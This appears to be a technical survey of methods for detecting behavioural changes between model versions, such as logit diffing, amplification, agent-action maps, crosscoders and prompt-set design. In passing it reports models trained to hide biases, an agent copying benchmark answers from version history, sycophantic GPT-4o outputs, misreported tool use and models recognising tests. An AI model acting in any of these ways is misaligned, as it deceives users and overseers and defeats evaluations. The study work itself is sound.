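2. Run both versions over this text. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the old logit from the new one for every token in the vocabulary.
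3. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.
5. Show these tokens to a person or a language model, who infers what the training was for.

Neither version generates text, so the method can detect changes in tokens too improbable to appear in a sample. One test model was a small Qwen model trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, a rise of that size would increase the probability of "cake" from one in a million to about 19 in a million.

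Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which derives a list of tokens from changes in internal activations. They gave each method's list to a GPT-5 agent that could also question both models, and a second model graded the agent's explanation of the training on a scale of 1 to 5. They repeated this with increasing amounts of ordinary text mixed into the training data, up to twice as much as the cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining's list contained more relevant tokens, and the agent that used it scored higher.

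A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then trained to hide them. The biases came from false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models (models that score responses during training), such as including chocolate in every recipe. One pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

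This count makes the method look more informative than it would be in a real audit, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had. For example, they matched "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would learn the topic but not the behaviour. The tokens also included digits, "XYZ" and common words. "Chocolate" was among the 100 largest increases at 12.5% of positions, and "for" was among them at 7.7%. In other models, mixing ordinary text into the training data often raised the logits of pornographic words unrelated to the training objective. A baseline from earlier, harmless updates would help an auditor discount such tokens.

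If a model has learned several things, a variant of the method can separate them by grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another programming words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

Diff Mining requires next-token probabilities from both versions on text the tester supplies, and both versions must use the same tokenizer. An API that returns only the top five log probabilities may not be enough, because the two versions' lists may share few tokens.

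The method can reveal the subject of a behaviour even if the text does not contain its trigger, as it did with "chocolate". The choice of text still matters, however. One model had a bias involving colour words in Spanish responses, and these words rose to the top of the list when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text. They did not test triggers that require an exact phrase.

The agent questions both models to check whether its guess is a false discovery. However, it is instructed to favour the token list when the list conflicts with the models' answers, which weakens the check.

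### Logit difference amplification

A tester can also use the difference between two models to generate text. Logit difference amplification exaggerates what the update changed, so that a behaviour the update made slightly more likely appears often enough to notice. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced it to find behaviours that occur too seldom for standard evaluations to catch. At each position, the software samples from

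log P_amplified = log P_new + α (log P_new − log P_old) + constant

where α sets the strength and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α at 0, this is simply the new version.

Suppose the first token of a harmful response has a probability of 0.01% under the old version and 0.1% under the new one. The update multiplied the token's odds by ten, and each unit of α multiplies them by ten again. The probability is about 1% at α = 1, 9% at α = 2 and 50% at α = 3.

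Users would still encounter the token at a rate of 0.1%, not at any of these percentages. Amplified rates also don't rank updates by risk. If another update raised the same token's probability from 0.05% to 0.1%, users would encounter it just as often, but its amplified probability at α = 3 would be only 0.8%. Amplification depends on the size of the change, so it can make a rare new behaviour look common while leaving the rate of an equally frequent old one almost unchanged.

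Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to estimate the real failure rate from an amplified one. They studied fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the original and beyond it. In their main example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model must write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through the code's running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At an amplification strength of 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 responses.

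The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α. The share of failures in the amplified batch gives one point on the line. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope by calculating how quickly the log probability of each failed response rises with α and averaging the results. They then extend the line back to the unamplified models to estimate how often those fail.

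This works only if the amplified rate is not too high. In the example above, extrapolating from α = 1 back to α = 0 gives the correct rate, 0.10%. At α = 3, the probability is already 50% and has begun to level off, so the same calculation gives 1.6%, 16 times the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues choose the strength by measuring how the KL divergence from the original model grows with α, which requires no labelled responses. If more than half of the responses in the final batch fail, the method gives no estimate.

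Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, including some for rates below 1 in 10,000. Some of the counts required hundreds of thousands of responses. The misses included one estimate that was about an eighth of the counted rate and another that was five times too high. Reweighting the same amplified responses by importance sampling sometimes did far worse. On one task, its estimate was about 1% of the counted rate because the amplified model did not produce the kinds of failure that the real model did.

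The evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code that software could check. Testers must also first define the failure, so they can use the method to measure a behaviour found through amplification but not to discover a new one.

Amplification requires a shared tokenizer and both versions' full next-token probabilities at every step, so in practice the tester usually needs the weights. If a prompt lacks a behaviour's trigger and both versions assign the same probabilities, no value of α will reveal the behaviour, because there is no difference to amplify. But if training also slightly raised the behaviour's probability on prompts without the trigger, amplification may reveal it.

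High values of α can lead to false discoveries because they can produce text that neither version would realistically write. Kocher and colleagues point out that a model may become incoherent before α is high enough to bring out the behaviour. A tester who finds something alarming should therefore calculate the response's probability under the new version without amplification, or sample that version directly. Even if that exact wording has a low probability, the new version may still say the same thing in other words.

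### Hypotheses written by a language model

Without log probabilities, a tester can ask a language model to read pairs of responses and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations:

1. Collect one response to each prompt from each version.
2. Have a language model list the differences within each pair.
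3. Convert the differences to embeddings, with the models' names removed, and group similar ones.
4. Have a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". Discard groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same version.
5. Have a judge model test each hypothesis on the original pairs, and then on responses to 500 new prompts.

The judge is not told which version a hypothesis refers to, and the software shuffles the order of the responses, because a judge given the expected answer might simply confirm it.

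Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. A third model reads the responses of the two versions under test, and the autoencoder identifies which of that model's features are active more often for one version's responses. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses. Both methods therefore need only text from the versions being compared.

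They scored the hypotheses on five criteria. *Frequency* is the share of new prompts on which the judge finds that a hypothesis applies to one response more than the other. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis is right about which version it fits better, so guessing gives 50%. *Acceptance rate* is the share of hypotheses that hold up on the original responses. Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for *interestingness* and *abstraction level*. A claim about punctuation has a low abstraction level, and one about reasoning or values has a high one.

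Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. For safety, the first hypothesis is usually much more useful, because it describes a rare but consistent change.

The table shows some of the hypotheses from the three comparisons. Gemma's fine-tuning taught it to assume that the user is female without saying so.

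| Comparison | Hypothesis about the second version | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
| The same | Gives shorter responses | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma before and after training to assume a female user | Invents facts | Language model | 26.5% | 72.0% |
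| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | Uses tables | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| The same | Uses the characters that form tables | Autoencoder | 9.2% | 95.7% |

The two methods produced hypotheses with similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness overall. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and usually more of them held up on the original responses. Both methods found undocumented formatting changes in Gemini, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. On average, though, the language model's hypotheses about Gemini were right only 63% of the time and the autoencoder's 72%, so many of them described weak tendencies.

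The most worrying hypothesis in the table has the lowest frequency, so a tester who looked first at the most common changes would read about shorter responses before harmful advice. Sorting by interestingness rating would not reliably fix this, because the ratings depend on wording. The language model's plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67, while the autoencoder's longer description of a similar change scored 4.33.

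Neither method detected that Gemma had learned to assume a female user. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal such an assumption. Even on those, with 200 responses per prompt from each version, the fine-tuned model did not make the assumption significantly more often than the original. Yet it did make it when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The hypotheses about Gemma described real side effects of the training, but a tester would have learned nothing from them about the training's purpose.

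Testing on new prompts removes many false discoveries, but not all. A wrong hypothesis that applies to only five new prompts still has a 1 in 32 chance of identifying the right version on all five. Among 40 such hypotheses, about one would appear perfectly accurate. Testing would also miss errors shared by the model that proposes the differences and the model that judges them. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. They recommend checking important findings by hand and do not consider either method ready to be used as a safety audit on its own.

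They also tried using KL divergence to find positions where the two versions of Gemini predicted very different next tokens, each with fairly high confidence, then sampled 20 continuations from each version. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether a heading began with "##" or used bold type. As with a mean divergence, large differences in style made other changes harder to notice.

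Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* replaces the fixed prompts with an agent that writes its own prompts, searches for differences and then validates the ones it finds. The agent can follow up a weak hint with more specific questions, so it may find a behaviour that no prompt in a fixed set would trigger. It is still very unlikely to guess an exact trigger phrase.

### Comparing what agents do

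When a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files, its final answer may reveal little about the steps it took. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares the actions that different groups of agents take. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose without naming the project, so searches for a function in two different programs get nearly the same description. The software converts the summaries to embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map. It then highlights regions where one group's actions are denser than the others', and a person reads examples from those regions.

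The groups can be different models on the same tasks or one model under different conditions. To check an update, a tester would use the old and new versions as the groups.

Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that its designers removed. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5, which was copying the original code from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores are consistent with a test of only 16 tasks, so each of these smaller drops would be just two tasks, and some of the decline could be ordinary variation between runs.

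To measure how much reading the method saves, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer must read to reach the first confirmed case of cheating. On three benchmarks, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions in Hodoscope's order and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. On the second benchmark, ranking actions without comparing groups raised the average from 4 to 62.

Hodoscope needs only records of the agents' actions. It cannot find a behaviour that never occurs in those records, and a behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. A behaviour that is equally common in both versions will not stand out either, which is acceptable when looking for the effects of an update but not when deciding whether the model is safe.

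A person decides whether each unusual cluster is misconduct or just a different way of working, and a language model may not be a good substitute. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history in another benchmark, the model called this a routine step. It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit. Once a person identifies a new kind of cheating, the tester can add examples of it to a judge's instructions and use that judge to measure it after later updates. Adding examples made two weaker judges better at detecting cheating but made one stronger judge worse, so the tester should check the revised judge against labelled examples.

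### Crosscoders

A tester with access to both versions' internal activations can look for differences that do not show in their output. A crosscoder is a network that learns a shared set of features and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. A feature that helps reconstruct only one model's activations is a candidate difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken improved the search by reserving some features for each model, and trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and conversations.

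Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen and found a feature in Qwen related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama related to American exceptionalism. They checked such features by strengthening or weakening them inside the model. For the Qwen feature, this turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off. In a simulation with known differences, a crosscoder with reserved features recovered more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the additional false differences because an auditor can investigate those but not a difference that the method missed.

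Other results suggest that the method itself makes some features look exclusive to one model. A report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on model internals, compared base models with fine-tuned versions and found almost the same number of exclusive features in each. Many were active in similar contexts, which is hard to explain if they represent what fine-tuning added. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the cause is still unknown, and that all the exclusive features disappeared after a change in how the crosscoder measured the size of features during training. A tester should therefore treat such a feature as only a possible difference until changing it inside the model also changes the model's behaviour.

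A crosscoder cannot learn a feature for a trigger that never appears in its training text, unless related text activates the same feature. Stage-wise model diffing, an earlier method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, isolated features linked to the hidden behaviour of sleeper agents. But it required the model checkpoints and their training datasets, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

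## Choosing prompts that cover alignment-relevant situations

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Every method so far depends on the prompts that the tester runs through the two versions. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its release tests left out the behaviour that changed. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

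The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's behavioural evaluations of the model generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet turned that work into deployment tests. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

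OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and completed the rollout on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also planned an early test phase for users who want to give feedback.

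A divergence score would probably have been high after this update, but OpenAI already knew that the model had changed. OpenAI did not have a score for sycophancy or enough prompts on which sycophancy does harm, such as one where a user describes a reckless plan and asks for encouragement. A prompt set covers only the situations that someone thought to include or that happened to appear in its source data.

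### Where prompts come from

Public benchmarks offer ready-made questions about known risks and an agreed way to score the answers, so testers can compare results across models. Many are formatted like exams, and they rarely show how often a problem will occur in use, because their designers choose questions for difficulty or severity.

Replaying real conversations gives a better estimate of how often a model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier GPT-5 model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the candidate model write the next response. A grader model labelled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to real traffic to check the predicted rates.

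Replayed conversations predicted changes in misbehaviour more accurately than an OpenAI test set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The test set did so 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

A test set of prompts on which an old version failed leaves out requests on which only the new version fails. It also exaggerates improvement if the tester does not run the old version again. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of requests, and the tester keeps 100 prompts on which it failed. On a second run, the same model will fail on about one of them, so an update that changed nothing would seem to remove about 99% of the failures.

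Predictions from replayed traffic can be wrong too. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that 1.7 in every 100,000 responses would show "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed. Replay was more accurate for the rates that did change, which are the ones a tester needs to know about. A sample of past traffic can also miss very rare failures and new uses of the model.

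Outside testers rarely have access to production traffic, but they can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict real-world rates of misaligned behavior. The predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

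Hand-written scenarios can cover situations that rarely occur in traffic, such as an operator announcing that it will shut the model down. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about accepting human oversight and 30 about self-interest, had another model reword each one six ways, and reviewed them against fixed criteria. One criterion was that no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is aligned. Another was that any claim to authority had to come from the setting, such as the system prompt, because a model may be right to doubt a user who merely claims to be in charge. Hand-written scenarios include only situations the writer thinks of, and they often look like tests.

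An auditing model can write many more scenarios and adapt them as a conversation develops. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. Sheahan and Carroll compared published Petri results with how often a judge model found any misaligned behaviour in responses to WildChat prompts. For 11 models evaluated by both methods, the results agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

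This agreement is surprising, since WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also predicts serious misbehaviour, or that common faults such as hallucination may largely determine Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, a tester needs to report results for the serious scenarios separately. To compare two versions on generated scenarios, the tester also has to save the conversations and replay them. Otherwise the auditor will have a different conversation with each version, which will add to the noise.

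### How the source changes the result

The source of the prompts can matter a great deal, as Meta's experience shows. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tracked false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, on two sets of prompts, one from internal conversations with contractors, researchers and content specialists, and the other from real users.

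On internal prompts, the false-refusal rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and ended near 20%, about a quarter below its starting rate. On user prompts, it fell from over 20% to under 5%. A tester's estimate of how often the latest version refuses harmless requests would therefore depend heavily on which set of prompts they used. Internal testers may raise sensitive subjects more often or deliberately test the model's limits, but Nie and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference.

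A reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a live test, one measure of user engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the user traffic, and they now treat a large gap between the two sources as a warning. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Meta appears to have trained a separate reward model on each kind of traffic.

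Nie and colleagues also control the mix of user conversations they sample. At least 10% must be opening messages, and no character may account for more than 3%, which keeps popular characters from dominating the sample. They remove near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, and they track language, region and conversation length. These rules change how often each kind of request appears, so a tester who follows them must reweight the results to estimate a rate across all users.

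### Long conversations, memory and reasoning

Single-turn prompts can miss changes that build up over a conversation. Suppose an update raises the probability that a model gives in to a user's false belief from 2% to 5% per turn. A single-turn test would measure a rise of three percentage points, but over 20 independent turns, the probability of giving in at least once would rise from 33% to 64%.

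*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of long ChatGPT conversations, found that behaviour through the same interface changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o, but graders still found sycophantic behaviour on almost every turn. According to the audit, ChatGPT can also redirect sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which outsiders cannot test automatically at scale.

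The simplest way to include long conversations is to fix everything up to the last user message and compare the next response. The comparison stays paired because both versions see the same history. However, that history contains the old version's replies, so the test cannot show how the new version would have steered the conversation. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions, although their traffic may have included few conversations in which small shifts accumulate.

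Test prompts should also account for memory and system prompts. OpenAI found that stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Testers can check for this by adding a few fixed user profiles to the prompts, since tests that always start with an empty history would miss it. Prompts for a customer-service product should include its system prompt.

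Testing under only one reasoning setting can miss a change entirely. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered the self-interest questions about as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a tester should run the safety prompts with reasoning on and off.

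### Tool use

When a model acts through tools, its choice of tool may be easier to compare than its text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use this to check whether a provider serves the model it claims:

1. Write 20 requests, such as scheduling a meeting, and offer several tools that could each do the job.
2. Send each request 50 times to both the trusted model and the provider, shuffling the order of the tools.
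3. Record which tool the model calls, with separate categories for no call and a malformed call.
4. For each request, square the difference between the two models' frequencies for each option. Add the squares across all requests and run a permutation test.

Suppose the trusted model chooses calendar tools A, B and C in 60%, 30% and 10% of samples, and the provider's model chooses them in 40%, 40% and 20%. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so this request contributes 0.06 before scaling. This is an MMD with the exact-match kernel, which works well here because the few possible answers recur often.

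AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Wang and colleagues then tested five models with three different system prompts each, leaving the weights unchanged. AgentProv flagged 1 of the 15 combinations, while Gao and colleagues' Hamming test flagged 10 and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test flagged 8. These flags are false alarms for an auditor who wants to identify the weights. But a tester who wants to detect every kind of update also needs to catch system prompt changes, which AgentProv would usually miss.

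A model's preference for one calendar over another doesn't show whether it is safe, but testers could use the same procedure with safety-relevant choices. For example, if a user asks an agent to free up disk space, the options could be to ask which files to remove, archive old files, or delete them immediately. The tester can then compare how often each version picks each option to see whether the new one is more likely to delete files without asking.

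Longer agent tasks are harder to replay, because the new version may run a command whose result nobody recorded. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A model shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool calls, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

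### Sensitive prompts and relevant prompts

Keeping only the prompts whose outputs change most after updates would tend to select prompts for which the model gives two or more outputs similar probabilities. Border inputs are the extreme case.

Selecting prompts for their sensitivity to updates would discard requests that the old version almost always refuses, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. The tester needs these prompts because harmless updates rarely change the responses to them, so even a few answers in place of refusals are strong evidence of a serious change.

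Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, give a theory of which prompts are informative for a particular purpose. Their aim is to tell whether a model has some property, such as a hidden bias, by comparing its responses with those of models already known to have or lack it. They write the squared distance between the responses of models f and f′ to prompt q as

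d²(q) = α₁(q) φ₁(f, f′) + … + αᵣ(q) φᵣ(f, f′)

Each of the r terms represents one way the two models differ. φ measures the size of that difference, and the weight α(q), from 0 to 1, measures how strongly prompt q brings it out. If a model was fine-tuned on political texts, a question about elections will have a high weight, and a question about baking may have a weight of zero.

Let ρ be the largest share of prompts that have zero weight for any one of these differences. The probability that m randomly chosen prompts all miss a particular difference is at most ρᵐ, so the probability of missing at least one of the r differences is at most

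r ρᵐ

Helm and colleagues prove that this quantity, plus a term that shrinks as the number of known models grows, is an upper bound on the probability that even the best classifier does no better than guessing. With five differences and ρ at 0.7, 13 prompts bring the quantity below 5%. With ρ at 0.99, 459 prompts are needed. If only one prompt in 10,000 has any weight, about 46,000 are needed, which is the same problem as the missed trigger.

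In one experiment, Helm and colleagues gave a Mistral model 100 different system prompts, half of which included a sentence telling it to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. Requests for recommendations exposed the bias much better than factual questions. They also estimated the prompts' weights from the responses alone. They built a table of distances with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of models, and used singular value decomposition to find the main pattern across the rows. In all three of their tasks, prompts selected this way gave fewer classification errors than randomly chosen ones. The selection matched the groups they had designed only weakly, scoring between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

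The estimate does not use the labels that identify the biased models, so it favours prompts that bring out whatever varies most across the collection, such as formatting if that is the main difference. To find good prompts for detecting sycophancy, a tester would need a collection in which sycophancy is the main difference, perhaps by training several flattering and several harmless variants of the same model. These prompts would still be tuned to the known fault, so they should supplement a broad sample rather than replace it.

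### Saturated and leaked prompts

A stratum is saturated when the old version already gets nearly everything right. It can no longer show improvement, but it may still detect deterioration well. In Kaplan's experiments, the smallest change the self-interest questions could detect was about three points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, because its answers varied so little, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it 63% to 85% of the time. A saturated stratum misses a weakening that rarely alters the response, such as a fall in refusal probability from 99.99% to 99.5%. Harder versions of the same requests can help expose it.

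Leakage into training data is a bigger problem, because the model may then behave well only on the prompts it has seen. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one on 48 of their tool requests. Their test could then no longer tell the two models apart on those requests (p = 1.00), though it still could on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This imitation was deliberate, but accidental training on a published prompt set could have a similar effect. Developers can keep test prompts out of training, as Meta did with its sampled conversations. An outside tester has less control, because sending a prompt to a hosted model also gives it to the provider.

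### Models that recognise tests

Even an unpublished prompt can look like a test to a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as evaluations or real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Replayed traffic reduces this problem considerably. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests for every type of traditional evaluation, including private ones. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

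Replaying a conversation can introduce a different cue if another developer's model wrote the earlier part. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations written by models from the same family as the one under test.

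A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act differently do not always go together. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. But OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

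If both versions recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, part of the error cancels in the comparison. The comparison is more misleading if the update changes how often the model recognises tests. Suppose both versions misbehave on 10% of the prompts they take for real use and on none of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises half of the prompts as tests and the new one recognises 90%, measured misbehaviour falls from 5% to 1%, although users would see no improvement. Measuring recognition in both versions, as Li and colleagues do, would reveal this.

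### Refreshing prompts without losing the comparison

Leakage and changes in how people use models are reasons to replace prompts regularly. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They suggest drawing conversations from the most recent traffic. However, a new set of prompts can change a score even if the model stays the same.

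Suppose a tester runs both versions on this year's prompts, and the old version refuses 8% while the new one refuses 9%. The update raised refusals by one percentage point. If the old version refused 12% of last year's prompts, comparing that figure with the new version's 9% would show a three-point fall, because the change of prompts lowered refusals by four points.

A practical approach is to keep most prompts fixed and replace a private portion on a schedule. If the old version did about equally well on both sets, but a new version does well on the fixed prompts and badly on the private ones, leakage of the fixed prompts is a likely explanation. This comparison requires the old version's responses, so a customer who expects a model to be withdrawn should run the next set of prompts on it beforehand and save the responses.

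### A design for 2,000 prompts

The number of prompts in each stratum determines how small a change the tester can detect there. Suppose the tester collects one response per prompt from each version and labels each response as a refusal or an answer. Let n be the number of prompts in the stratum, d the share whose label differs between two runs of the old version, and δ the change in refusal rate. If the update flips labels in one direction and the usual random flips continue, the share of labels that differ between versions is about d + δ. The standard error of the measured change in refusal rate is then about √((d + δ)/n).

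Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time. This gives

δ = 2.8 √((d + δ) / n)

With 200 agent tasks and d at 8%, the solution is 7.9 percentage points. The table applies the formula to an invented design with assumed values of d, which a tester would instead measure by running the old version twice. The last column uses a stricter limit of 0.05/8 for each stratum to allow for eight separate tests.

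| Stratum and source | Prompts | d | Detectable change, one test | Detectable change, eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, from recent traffic | 500 | 4% | 3.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Harmless requests that look risky, from benchmarks and traffic | 300 | 10% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Clearly harmful requests, from benchmarks and experts | 300 | 1% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Health, distress and personal decisions, from traffic and experts | 200 | 6% | 7.2 | 10.2 |
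| Long conversations, replayed or generated by an auditor | 200 | 8% | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| Agent tasks with tools, replayed or hand-written | 200 | 8% | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| Product system prompts and stored memories, hand-written | 200 | 6% | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Private mixture, replaced regularly | 100 | 6% | 11.8 | 17.2 |

A single test on all 2,000 prompts could detect an overall change of about 1.7 points. But if refusals fell by 8 points only on agent tasks, the overall rate would fall by 0.8 points, and the pooled test would probably miss it. The overall rate also does not estimate the refusal rate users experience, because harmful requests make up a far larger share of the prompt set than of ordinary traffic. To estimate the rate users experience, the tester has to weight each stratum by its share of real use.

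These limits are large for the most dangerous requests. Detecting a one-point fall in refusals of clearly harmful requests would take about 1,570 prompts in that stratum, even with so little noise. Moving prompts there from the ordinary stratum would help, but the prompt set would then reveal fewer unexpected problems. Kaplan's own results are similar in scale, with a smallest detectable change of between 11 and 23 points on only 35 harmful requests. The models' randomness caused most of the noise and the classifier only 2% to 16%, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

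Rewording existing prompts is an easy way to enlarge a stratum, but responses to different wordings of one question tend to change together. If the 200 agent tasks were 40 tasks in five wordings each, and the responses to all five always flipped together, the smallest detectable change would be about 26 points instead of 7.9.

Refusals are also the wrong measure for some of these groups of prompts. GPT-4o's sycophantic version mostly answered users too agreeably, so a tester would need to score the responses about health and personal decisions for sycophancy as well.

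## From a divergence score to a decision to re-evaluate

Once a developer has a divergence score for an update, someone has to decide whether to run the safety evaluations again. The usual approach is to set a threshold and re-evaluate when the score exceeds it. Repeated runs of an unchanged model provide enough data to set a threshold for detecting a change. Setting a threshold for changes that warrant a full evaluation also requires data on past updates and an estimate of how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

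### Setting a threshold from the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the old version twice, with the same prompts and number of samples as in a real comparison, and calculates the divergence score between the two runs. Repeating this many times shows how high the score gets by chance. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that 5% of these scores exceed.

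The number of repeats determines how much the tester can trust the threshold. With 20 independent comparisons, using the highest score as the threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 4.8% on average, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true rate is above 14%. With 1,000 comparisons, the number that Chauvin and colleagues ran on each original model, the true rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the 5% target. Comparing ten runs in every possible pairing yields 45 scores, but these are a poor substitute for independent comparisons because a single unusual run affects nine of them.

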